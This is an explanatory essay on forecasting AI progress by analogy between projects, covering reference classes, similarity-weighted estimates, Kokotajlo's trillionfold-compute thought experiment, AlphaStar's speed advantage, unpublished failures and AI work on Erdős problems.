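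| Past project | Outcome | First analyst's weight | Second analyst's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the first analyst, the successes have a total weight of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6 out of 2.2, so p is 73%. For the second, the total is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 out of 2.3, so p is 35%. Equal weights would give 60%. The closest-case rule would give 100% with the first analyst's ratings and 0% with the second's. The analysts agree on every fact about the past, so their estimates differ only because they rated similarity differently.

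The consistency conditions don't determine the weights. Gilboa and colleagues suggest estimating them from past data rather than choosing them by judgement. For example, a case's weight s could shrink with its distance from the new case according to s = exp(−w × d²), where d is the difference between the two cases on some feature, such as budget. If w is 0, the feature has no effect, and if w is 2, a case at a distance of 1 gets a weight of only 0.14. *Asymptotic theory for empirical similarity models* uses a model in which each outcome is the weighted average of all earlier outcomes plus random noise, and shows that w can be estimated reliably when there are enough cases. But with five projects and several features, each with its own w, many combinations of values would fit the past outcomes about equally well.

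The formula uses only relative similarity. If the first analyst decided that all five projects were poor matches and divided every weight by ten, p would still be 73%. One remedy is to add a general base rate as if it were another case. If 20% of all ambitious game-playing projects succeed, and that figure gets a weight of 1, the original weights give (1.6 + 0.2) / (2.2 + 1), or 56%. The reduced weights give 30%, which is much closer to the base rate, as is appropriate when the completed projects are poor matches.

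A weighted average cannot be higher than the best past outcome. If beating a professional counts as 1 and failing to counts as 0, every StarCraft program before AlphaStar scores 0, so the estimated probability that AlphaStar succeeds is 0% whatever the weights. A forecaster could get a higher figure by including AlphaGo's success at Go, but would have to judge whether a Go program belongs in the comparison. With ten failed StarCraft programs weighted 1 each and AlphaGo weighted 0.5, the estimate would be about 5%.

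### Who chooses the class?

Supporters of reference classes see them as a defence against convenient analogies. A team that wants its project approved can nearly always find one similar success, but it has more trouble explaining away a table of 40 projects, most of which failed. In the McKinsey interview, Lovallo accepts that people can tweak a class to get the answer they want. He recommends that the whole team, including the most senior decision maker, agree on the cases before anyone sees the result. He also says he has always been able to find a class, since even a completely new product resembles something if described broadly enough.

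Lovallo's example is EMI, the British music company that developed an early medical CT scanner in the 1970s and eventually lost money on it. He would compare EMI with companies entering the medical device business for the first time, whose chance of success was low. This is reasonable, but he chose that class knowing that EMI had lost money. At the time, an EMI manager could have argued for comparing EMI with companies that owned a breakthrough technology, and might have found a much higher success rate.

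Critics think this difficulty has no general solution. Any two things are alike in some respects, as *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* illustrates with a green hat and a green truck, so a forecaster needs a way to decide which similarities matter. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". One person compares the invention of the internet with that of agriculture, and another compares it with television. Both have a reference class, but neither class shows who is right. Yudkowsky adds that the experiments supporting the method involved very similar cases, such as one year's Christmas shopping and the next.

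Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" has made the problem worse. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class. People then trust the other methods because reference classes did well in forecasting research. They can trust analogies for the same reason. Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because the cases may be few and the similarities weak.

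Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes, but he recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the method instead. A forecaster who says "on the outside view, this game-playing project will fail" might mean that 16 of 20 similar projects failed, or only that the plan sounds too ambitious. One reviewer of the post replied that the distinction had improved their predictions, and that people still use the words "truth" and "entropy" even though those are misused too. The reviewer would keep the term and ask people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this advice "very sensible" but still recommended dropping the term.

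Supporters advise collecting many cases, fixing the list before looking at the outcomes, and adjusting the base rate only slightly. Critics advise stating how the reference class was chosen, and using another method if no good class exists. Bartha's conditions suggest also asking what caused the outcomes in the source projects. Fixing the list early prevents people from changing it after seeing a result they dislike. It is less effective against an experienced analyst, who can often guess which list will produce the higher figure. Tests of the method on films or coursework provide little evidence about how to choose between two very different classes.

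Knowing what caused the past results can sometimes settle that choice. Suppose, in another invented example, that large laboratories reached professional standard in 9 of 12 attempts at video games, and small teams did so in 4 of 40. The forecast for the team strategy game plan is 75% using the first class, 10% using the second, and 25% using both together. If large laboratories do better mainly because they can afford to train for longer, the forecaster should find out this laboratory's training budget. If the budget is equally likely to be large or small, the forecast is midway between 75% and 10%, or about 43%. But if large laboratories did better because they attempted easier games, neither the budget nor the size of the laboratory is the right thing to ask about.

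## How have people argued from game-playing systems to much larger projects?

Nobody has finished a training run a billion times larger than AlphaStar's, so forecasters have no comparable runs from which to predict the outcome of one. Several people have instead taken a well-documented result from a single game-playing program and extended it over many orders of magnitude, or to a very different kind of task. Some steps in these arguments have much better evidence than others.

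### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that every computer had become 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster in 2016. AlphaStar and the language model GPT-3 had each taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. With the faster computers, a laboratory could use 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo asked what researchers could then build within five years using the methods known in 2020. He estimated a 90% chance that this would include transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

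The number mattered because of a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with current methods, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then how soon someone could afford it. Kokotajlo measured one of her graphs with a ruler and concluded that she gave 10^35 FLOP about a 50% chance of being enough. Raising that chance to 80%, and the chances for smaller amounts in proportion, multiplies each by 1.6. Cotra's forecast reached 30% shortly after 2040, and 30% × 1.6 is 48%, so the date with even odds moves from just after 2050 to just after 2040.

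Kokotajlo sketched five projects that could use the extra compute. The one modelled on AlphaStar, which he called OmegaStar, is a game-playing network the size of a human brain.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's size | About 10^8 parameters | Measured |
| AlphaStar's training compute | About 10^23 FLOP | Estimated from the finished project |
| Make the network 10^7 times larger | About 10^15 parameters | Assumed, to match a human brain |
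| Train it to AlphaStar's level at StarCraft | At most 10^30 FLOP | Extrapolated, mainly from language models |
| Give it as much practice at each of 30,000 games | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Assumed that no game needs more than StarCraft |
| Skills learned in one game help in others | None | Assumed, as a possibility |

The 10^30 figure comes from multiplying AlphaStar's compute by the increase in size, since each round of training takes more compute in a larger network. Kokotajlo wrote "at most" because larger models seem to need less data to reach a given level of performance. He was confident of this for language models but less so for AlphaStar's design. Some people he consulted worried that a larger version might perform worse, because the signal that corrects the parameters can fade as it passes back through a large network.

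The post gives the total for 30,000 games as 10^34 FLOP, or 10% of the budget. The correct product is 3 × 10^34, or 30%. OmegaStar still fits, but with less room for error. If each game took four times as much compute as Kokotajlo allowed, the total would exceed 10^35.

A larger gap in the argument is that AlphaStar's strength depended heavily on a large archive of recorded human matches, not only on practice time. Few of the 30,000 games on sale in the online shop Steam are likely to have such an archive. OpenAI Five learned without recordings, but many games on Steam have no opponent to beat, so neither project shows how well a network would learn them.

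### The critics and Kokotajlo's replies

A reviewer of the post liked its central question but thought that the five designs "describe inputs, not outcomes". One design puts a huge language model through an evolutionary search of 50,000 generations. The reviewer calculated that GPT-3's actual budget would have covered a smaller version with about 1,600 generations. Nobody had run that version or could say what it would have produced, so readers couldn't tell whether 50,000 generations would be enough to achieve any particular result.

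Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the outcomes at greater length. He left this out mainly to save space, and partly because he was uneasy about publishing a strong case that a particular design for very powerful AI would work. He hoped critics would explain why OmegaStar or the others would fail. He said he could have argued that AlphaStar is superhuman at StarCraft and "therefore OmegaStar should be superhuman at all games". The premise is doubtful, since some people on the European ladder still ranked above the October version of AlphaStar. His other main argument, that language models had improved steadily with size, had better evidence but was not about games.

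A second critic, writing in the comments, chose a different design, "Neuromorph", as a test. It would involve scanning a human brain, simulating it with random guesses for the missing details, and adjusting the guesses until the simulation did something intelligent. The critic asked why nobody had done this with the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. At Kokotajlo's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second, simulating 100 worms for a day in each of 100 generations would have taken about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3.

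Kokotajlo replied that copying a worm faithfully is a different task, because Neuromorph needs only to produce something that works, and he had heard that neural networks "want to work". He also thought that worms might be unusually hard to simulate for their size, because their genes can specify each of the 302 neurons individually, while human genes can't do this for billions. The critic found this plausible but not very persuasive, because any such project has many details, some of them very difficult, and "you only find those by actually trying to solve the problem". Convincing answers to every problem the critic could name would not have removed the worry, which was about problems nobody had yet thought of. The critic had similar doubts about the other designs.

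Unknown details matter even with an enormous amount of compute. Kokotajlo estimated that simulating one brain for a year takes about 10^25 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP allows ten billion attempts. If the plan leaves ten choices open, each with ten options, trying every combination once takes all ten billion. A guided search would need far fewer attempts, but only if partly correct designs do better than completely wrong ones. If nearly every combination produces gibberish, the results can't guide the search.

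Five different designs give some protection against the failure of any one. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one would work 97% of the time. But all five could share a weakness, and Kokotajlo allowed for this when he later lowered his answer from 90% to 80%. He gave OmegaStar and one other design about a 15% chance of failing because improvement with size would stop. He gave the remaining designs a 30% chance of failing too, so this added only 0.15 × 0.3, or about 5%, to the chance that all five would fail. He added another 10% for the possibility that important skills need training on very long tasks, which would take too much compute even with 10^35 FLOP available, and 5% for reasons nobody had thought of.

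He made no further reduction for the tendency of projects to be harder than they look, because he thought people's reluctance to predict strange things was a stronger bias in the other direction. The critics' case rests largely on projects being harder than they look. Nobody in the exchange offered a count of past designs that were equally ambitious and vague, which would have been the most relevant evidence.

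Another researcher who debated the post gave 10^35 FLOP a 65% chance of being enough, but 10^29 only 25%. The 25% estimate matters more for near-term forecasts because it covers the amounts of compute that people will reach first. Kokotajlo thought that somebody confident that a trillionfold increase would be enough should also give a millionfold increase a fair chance, since it would be odd to be sure that the threshold lay just below 10^35. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves a wide range of dates open.

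### How the argument looks in 2026

No laboratory has built OmegaStar, and the thought experiment can't be tested directly against events, because it assumes that methods stay at their 2020 level. Reaching 10^35 FLOP would take about 200 million times the compute of the largest known training run, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for leading language models, training compute would reach that level in about 12 years.

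Better methods have shortened the time needed to reach much larger projects. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, compares Cotra's forecast with later data on "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 revision of her model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the higher one.

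The biggest error was in the efficiency of training methods, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. Her estimate came mainly from one study of image-recognition programs, and she had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives a median date of 2030 for human-level general AI, instead of 2043.

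Kokotajlo was therefore probably right that Cotra's dates were too late. But he focused on how much compute 2020's methods would need, which is still unresolved, and treated his other disagreements with her report as minor. An input he had not stressed turned out to move the date by more than a decade.

The systems that followed also developed differently from OmegaStar. Kokotajlo started with a game player and added reading the entire internet to use up spare compute. The later systems learned from text first, and reinforcement learning then improved on what they had learned. His broader claim, that 2020's approach would go a long way with more compute, has held up better than his example. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the progress since 2020 to larger data centres and steady gains in efficiency, without a completely new approach.

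### From search in games to reasoning models

A chess or Go program usually searches during the game, which means it tries out possible moves and replies, evaluates the positions they lead to, and picks the most promising move. A program without search immediately plays a move based on its training. Until 2024, leading language models worked mostly in this second way, using about the same amount of computation for each word of an answer, however hard the question was.

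Noam Brown, who built poker programs as a doctoral student, found that search could improve a program as much as an enormous amount of training. He told the technology podcast No Priors that his early programs sorted about 2.5 billion possible hands into groups and treated all the hands in a group alike. Each year he increased the number of groups, from 5,000 to 30,000 and then 90,000, and the larger program always beat the previous one. But after two months of training on a thousand processors, his program still lost clearly to professionals over 80,000 hands. The program played instantly, while the professionals sometimes thought about a difficult hand for a minute.

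Brown then calculated that adding search would help as much as making the program 100,000 times larger. In three years, he had made it about 100 times larger. He spent the next year on search, and in 2017 his program Libratus became the first to defeat top players at two-player no-limit poker.

Search had not transferred easily from one game to the next. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could judge a position partly by adding up the value of the pieces. Nobody could write a similar formula for Go, so the same approach failed there until AlphaGo used a trained network to judge positions. Poker needed new methods because players can't see one another's cards. An argument from these games to language models therefore had to assume that somebody would again find the methods needed to make search work.

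In February 2023, before reasoning models existed, Brown, then at Meta, said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that how language models could use extra computation while answering was an open question. He said that finding a way would bring "huge, huge gains", but that the methods used in poker and Go had been fairly specific to those games and language models would need a truly general one. His forecast was conditional on someone finding such a method, and he gave no date or probability for that.

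By May 2024 Brown was working on reasoning at OpenAI. That month he gave a lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (Brown, 2024). According to its abstract, the lecture would cover the role of search in games and its possible uses in machine learning more broadly. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, about four months later. Brown was already inside the project when he gave the lecture, so it is much weaker evidence of foresight than the 2023 interview.

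Later accounts suggest a closer connection with games. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* presents o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaGo. But a reasoning model writes out a long line of working before it answers, whereas a Go program searches through legal moves. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of working that lead to correct answers more frequent. The analogy held only for the general claim that more computation when answering can replace a great deal of training. Sequoia Capital also describes combining language models with this kind of reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories, so others besides Brown probably expected it to be valuable.

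The poker result also couldn't show how good a language model has to be before extra computation helps it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was probably too weak to gain much from writing out many steps of reasoning. If so, a forecaster who applied the argument to that year's language models would have wrongly expected the next experiment to work, even though the idea was right.

The gains were large enough to show up in the trend for how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Astral Codex Ten notes that this trend bent in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and describes the change as interesting but too small to upset a forecast made in orders of magnitude. Brown hadn't said what scale "huge, huge gains" referred to, so whether this change qualifies depends on the scale used.

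Brown had also used game results to choose an earlier project. In 2019, after AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, his colleagues were discussing which game to try next. He told No Priors that the board game Settlers of Catan seemed too easy, because a team of five could probably master it in a year. They chose Diplomacy because they expected it to require fundamentally new techniques. Its seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves together, and a program that could do this in ordinary language felt like science fiction to Brown.

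About three years later their program, Cicero, played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part more than once. This shows that a project can succeed quite quickly even when the people who chose it thought existing methods were not enough. The team never tried Catan, so their results don't test Brown's one-year estimate.

### How far beyond people?

Cicero played better than most people but was not far ahead of the best. Forecasters disagree about whether a very strong general system would be. Many who expect a wide lead cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself, without any human games, and soon became far stronger than any person. In an online discussion of the analogy, one participant asked why people so seldom mention AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which reached the top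 level without getting far ahead of the best players.

Another participant thought that real-time games were a poor comparison, since a program making 3,000 actions a minute could beat a person making 400 without being any cleverer. Even with a speed limit, a program wastes fewer of its actions. This is a fair reason to doubt that a StarCraft victory measures reasoning, but it can't explain AlphaStar's small lead, because extra speed should have made the lead larger. The October version was also capped at the equivalent of 264 actions a minute, so the 3,000 figure doesn't apply to it.

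DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaStar may explain some of the difference. AlphaStar had to move a camera and act at roughly human speed, while a Go program can play at full strength. Nobody would limit a program doing practical work this way just to be fair to people. But agents in DeepMind's test runs did worse when trained without the speed limit, so an unrestricted AlphaStar might not have been far ahead of human players.

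The rules of a game also limit how much better the stronger player can appear. In Go, both players see the whole board, and a much stronger player nearly always wins. In StarCraft, players have to guess what their opponent is building, and a weaker player can win through a lucky guess. If such luck gave the best human a 30% chance of winning each game against a perfect player, the perfect player would win a best-of-five match only 84% of the time and ten games in a row less than 3% of the time. Its record would look like AlphaStar's, even though no player could be better.

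Another way to measure a program's lead over people is to see whether a person's advice still helps it. Brown told No Priors that in chess it was no longer clear that a human partner added much. In Go, he said, programs were far stronger than people but still made a few very strange mistakes in each game, so a human could help. In Diplomacy, an experienced partner helped a great deal. Superhuman ability in Go is therefore less simple than the AlphaZero analogy suggests, since a program can be far better than people on average and still have weaknesses that a person would notice.

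Those weaknesses matter much more when an opponent can find them. MaNa beat an AlphaStar prototype by repeating one trick, and Brown said in his Imbue interview that people are very good at finding such exploits. His poker programs aimed for a strategy that opponents couldn't beat even if they knew it. This suggests that a general system would have a wide lead on tasks like proving theorems, where the problem doesn't adapt to the solver, and a less certain lead in negotiation or security, where other people adapt to it. Both analogies can then be right, but about different tasks.

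With only AlphaZero and AlphaStar to compare, the similarity formula mostly returns the forecaster's own opinion of which is closer to the untried project. A new StarCraft project could provide better evidence. The largest known training run used about 5,000 times as much compute as AlphaStar. If a successor with that much compute easily beat every professional under the same speed limit, AlphaStar's lead was most likely narrow because DeepMind stopped early. One participant in the online discussion assumed that such a successor would win easily, but saw no commercial reason for anyone to pay for one.

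## Where do analogies between projects break down?

The arguments from games to larger projects all began with a description of what a finished program had achieved. An analogy can fail because that description is wrong, before anyone compares the two projects. It can also fail in at least four other ways.

### A result that is not what it seems

DeepMind said the December 2018 version of AlphaStar played at about human speed. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts checked this against the replay files, which record every command. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached 495 actions a minute and MaNa 615.

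AlphaStar was the slower player by these figures, but they include useless actions. MaNa's action rate peaked early in the game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either any new orders. AlphaStar's peaked in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions there were precisely timed combat orders. When Korzekwa added pointless commands to his own play, his rate rose from 50 to 130 actions a minute, and he did about as well as before.

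He then looked only at the fastest five seconds of fighting, in 15 games between professionals and in AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa.

| Peak speed in combat | Actions a minute |
|---|---|
| Usual range for professionals | 200–350 |
| Most he could confirm for any professional | 400–450 |
| Lowest peak for a professional who won | 215 |
| Lowest peak for AlphaStar in a win | Just under 500 |

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. His counts were rough, because he judged by eye when a player was mainly fighting and his software could misplace events by a few seconds. But he had looked for unusually fast professionals, which should have made the gap in speed smaller. AlphaStar could also follow the whole map without moving a camera, which he thought helped it significantly, though he couldn't say how much.

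A forecaster who believes that AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals through better strategy might expect a similar system to be good at planning a company's deliveries. If it won mostly by clicking faster and more precisely, the games are weak evidence about planning. A forecaster can catch this mistake by checking the detailed record instead of the summary figures, and by finding out what help the system had.

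Some systems have human help that outsiders don't see. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* gives two examples. Both large driverless-taxi services in San Francisco had remote staff who helped the cars out of trouble every couple of minutes. A chain of supermarkets without checkouts needed an hour or more of staff time per customer, because people watched video to work out what each customer had taken.

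In other cases the system does the work itself, but the work is easier than it sounds. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Scientific American reported that in under a year, AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved on a website that tracks them. Most of that help was searching the literature and finding solutions that people had already published.

A corrected description can still support an analogy. A forecaster can reason instead from AlphaStar's October 2019 results, which it achieved under much stricter limits. Those results are a reason to expect a very strong player, but not one that beats every professional.

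### Performance and competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks argued that when people see a machine perform a task, they credit it with the general competence of a person who can do the same task. If a person tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a baby could play. Programs could already label such photos, but they couldn't answer any questions.

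Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that benchmark names make this worse. After programs beat the human score on tests with names like "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But a program can do well on such a test by using shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that happen to go with the right answers.

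AlphaStar's wins raise the same problem. Korzekwa concluded for AI Impacts that either AI could now plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics, or StarCraft needs less of these abilities than it seems to. AlphaStar's games on the European ladder give some support to the second explanation, because it sometimes made mistakes that skilled human players almost never make. It blocked itself into its own base with new buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, and kept using tactics that weren't working.

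One way to check an analogy is to list what else a person with the system's skill could do, then test the system on the items the target project needs. Another is to change the rules slightly. Brooks notes that human players can adapt to a small rule change, but AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not.

Sometimes a system does have the wider competence. Current chatbots that accept images can answer all of Brooks's questions about Frisbee. He was right about the photo labellers of 2017, but anyone who took his warning to mean that machine skills are always narrow would have underestimated later systems.

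### First steps

Mitchell also revives an older objection to how people have greeted one system after another, including Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3, as a first step towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It assumes that all AI research moves along one continuous path to human-level AI, so that any improvement counts as progress towards that goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

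Dreyfus's 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a recurrent pattern in AI research of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018). Self-driving cars are one of Mitchell's examples. In 2016 Business Insider predicted that 10 million of them would be on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving Teslas within about a year. Neither prediction came true.

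How much an early success should raise a forecast depends on how the remaining steps are related to it. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or 11%, and success at the first step raises it only to 0.8^9, or 13%. But suppose instead that all ten steps succeed or fail together, depending on whether the method keeps improving with more compute, and that the chance of this is 50%. Then a single success raises the forecast from 50% to 100%. A forecaster should therefore list the remaining steps and ask whether the cause of the first success would also produce the others.

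In mathematics, a first step did lead further. Language models became very good at Olympiad problems, difficult competition puzzles with known answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that this didn't necessarily mean they would be useful in research. But mathematicians who tried them found that they could help prove new results, sometimes in a day instead of the weeks or months it would once have taken. GPT-3, which Mitchell listed among the supposed first steps, was an early product of the approach that led to these models.

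### Failures that nobody publishes

Laboratories choose what to announce, which misled Irpan about the ladder test. They also choose which results to publish. Suppose that teams attempt 100 similar projects and 20 succeed. The teams publish all 20 successes but only 10 of the 80 failures. A forecaster who reads every published account will see 20 successes in 30 projects and estimate a success rate of 67%, when the real rate is 20%.

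The size of the error is easier to see in odds:

published odds = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published)

Suppose 20 of every 100 projects succeed, so the true odds of success are 1 to 4. If teams publish every success but only one failure in eight, the published odds are 2 to 1, eight times the true odds. A forecaster who can estimate how often teams publish failures relative to successes can reverse the calculation. If teams published failures half as often as successes, published odds of 2 to 1 would mean true odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% success rate.

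Leaving out failed projects also makes it harder to see why others succeed. Suppose 15 of the 20 successful teams used self-play, and so did 60 of the 80 that failed. Self-play made no difference, since three-quarters of each group used it. But someone who saw only the successful teams could easily conclude that self-play was why they succeeded.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls announcements of AI solutions to open mathematical problems "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many problems the models tried. Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, therefore selected 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks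 every step of a proof.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. This comes to about $10,000 per solution, which nobody could have worked out from the solutions alone. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. An accurate news story about the five solutions could still have left out the 63 conjectures that remained open.

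The extra attempts also show that a 3% success rate doesn't mean a 3% chance on each problem. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed.

Other counts give different rates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1% or 2% succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 372 sets of related results from a model that had attempted about 4,000 research problems. If each set resolved one problem, the rate was about 9%, though OpenAI had not finished checking all of the results. The models, problems and budgets all differed, so comparing these rates does not measure progress. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*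 does list statistics on attempted problems, which are needed to calculate a success rate, among the details that the company released.

Selective reporting matters much less when the question is whether something is possible. One checked proof of an open conjecture shows that a model can produce such a proof, however many failures went unreported.

### Conditions that the source relied on

AlphaStar could practise a great deal because StarCraft runs on a computer, and some of its agents played the equivalent of up to 200 years in training. A laboratory that wanted 200 years of practice from 100 physical robots would have to run them nonstop for two years. AlphaStar also had a clear measure of success and a large archive of human games. Other projects may lack one or more of these advantages.

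| Task | Cheap practice | Clear measure of success | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | Yes | A win or a loss | 971,000 recorded games |
| Driving on public roads | Only in a simulator, which may leave out rare events | No single one | Plentiful |
| Writing novels | Yes | None that readers agree on | Plentiful |
| Proving theorems in Lean | Yes | The checker accepts the proof or rejects it | Plentiful, though Lean's library lacks some standard results |

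Brooks makes a related distinction between closed and open worlds. A chessboard never has an unexpected piece on it, so more computing power was eventually enough to deal with all the special cases. Drivers face blizzards, tumbleweed, drifting plastic bags and countless other rare situations, and they cope using general abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Brooks argues that a system without such abilities needs training for every one of these situations, and that more computing power won't solve the problem.

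A forecaster can learn which conditions matter by looking at what happened when researchers removed them from the source project. For example, DeepMind tested AlphaStar without human recordings, which showed how heavily it relied on them. If nobody has tested removing a condition, it is unclear how much the analogy depends on it.

A project can still succeed if it lacks a condition that helped an earlier one, because a team can sometimes do without the condition or create it. OpenAI Five learned without human games. Mathematicians normally have to check a proof by hand, but Lean immediately checks any proof written in it.

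### Pessimistic analogies

Sceptics also argue from past projects, and they make similar mistakes. In 1965 Dreyfus saw signs of stagnation in game playing, language translation and pattern recognition, and computers have since become very good at all three. The AI researcher Seymour Papert mocked Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Robots have since played it against people. Dreyfus had warned against assuming that early progress would continue, but a stall in one period's methods is also poor evidence about later methods.

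In November 2019, shortly after DeepMind published its final AlphaStar results, someone who had watched a lot of professional StarCraft posted a more careful argument of this kind online. The critic thought AlphaStar was impressive as reinforcement learning but showed little progress towards general AI. It controlled its units superbly and carried out a few standard openings very well, but it rarely adapted to its opponent. In one game it trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran factories can lift off the ground, so a human player would have moved one. AlphaStar destroyed a building, then started rebuilding it before the units could get out.

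The author attributed such blunders to a lack of causal reasoning, which here means considering how an opponent could reply to a move and choosing a different move if the reply is too strong. In the training league, agents that used a weak strategy lost to agents that exploited it, so better strategies gradually replaced it without any agent needing to work out why it was weak. The author therefore expected AlphaStar to have no good response to strategies that had never come up in the league. For example, AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so its Terran and Protoss agents had never practised against a strong late-game Zerg. The author believed that known reinforcement learning designs could only ever imitate causal reasoning, and only with enormous resources, and called causal reasoning "the biggest known unknown on the way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

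The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He saw causal reasoning as another kind of computation, which training could eventually find. AlphaStar's network had only about 80 million parameters, so its failure to learn causal reasoning was weak evidence about much larger networks. He also pointed to AlphaZero's network, which plays Go at a professional level even without search and handles positions that were not in its training data. He asked how this differed from the reasoning that AlphaStar supposedly lacked.

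The author replied that AlphaZero's training had search built into it, and that such search is impossible in StarCraft. Christiano thought search mainly saved compute, and was willing to bet that AlphaStar's training method could produce similar Go play with less than ten times as much compute. By the end they agreed that reinforcement learning could produce causal reasoning in principle. The author still thought current designs would need a prohibitive amount of compute and that a new kind of design was probably needed.

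Some of the evidence in the post needed correcting. The author had guessed that DeepMind was giving up while appearing to claim victory, but withdrew that guess after AlphaStar's exhibition games against Serral. The rest of the critique stood, because AlphaStar still placed buildings badly and seemed not to have mastered scouting or late-game strategy. Commenters found that the game with the trapped units came from a version partway through training, although its rating was close to the final version's. Another commenter had said that AlphaStar never scouted enemy buildings, but later accepted that it did, though not well.

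The main weakness was inferring a missing ability from blunders. A person who walled in their own army and demolished a building to free it would clearly not understand the game, and would lose to almost everyone. AlphaStar did this and still beat most people. Blunders are therefore as unreliable as successes for judging a machine's abilities by human standards.

About a year later, the author stood by the post and extended it to GPT-3, writing that both systems had become much better at forming useful concepts but that neither seemed to have anything like a causal model. By 2026, successors to GPT-3 were proving new theorems. In September, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written it out fully in Lean.

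One of GPT-6 Astra's solutions in the tests by Adamczewski and Bloom settled a question Erdős asked in 1931. He conjectured that if every selection from a set of n numbers has a different total, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, then the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. There was no published solution to copy, and Lean would have rejected the proof if any step had not followed.

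Proofs like this require working out what follows from an assumption and changing course when it leads nowhere, which is close to what the author said was missing. A defender of the post could reply that mathematics has exact rules and no opponent, and that reasoning models are the new design the author thought necessary. The diagnosis of AlphaStar and GPT-3 may therefore have been right. But the gap was a poor reason to expect a long delay, since the first widely used reasoning model appeared less than five years after the post. The author had given no date and wasn't confident that the post would still be timely a year later.

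Brooks was much more confident. He wrote that language models "cannot reason at all", and that saying they do leads to "gross failures" in predicting how well the technology will work. The proofs are consistent with his claim if he meant only that language models don't work the way people do. But a forecaster who relied on his claim would not have expected a language model to settle a question that had been open for 95 years.

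## When can small trial runs replace analogy?

AlphaStar and a planned system for a new team game differ in their rules, data and budget. A laboratory can often get a much closer comparison by first running small versions of its own plan. It trains several systems with the same method and data but less compute, plots the results, and extends the trend to the full budget. The trial runs are then the source projects and the full run is the target, and ideally they differ only in size.

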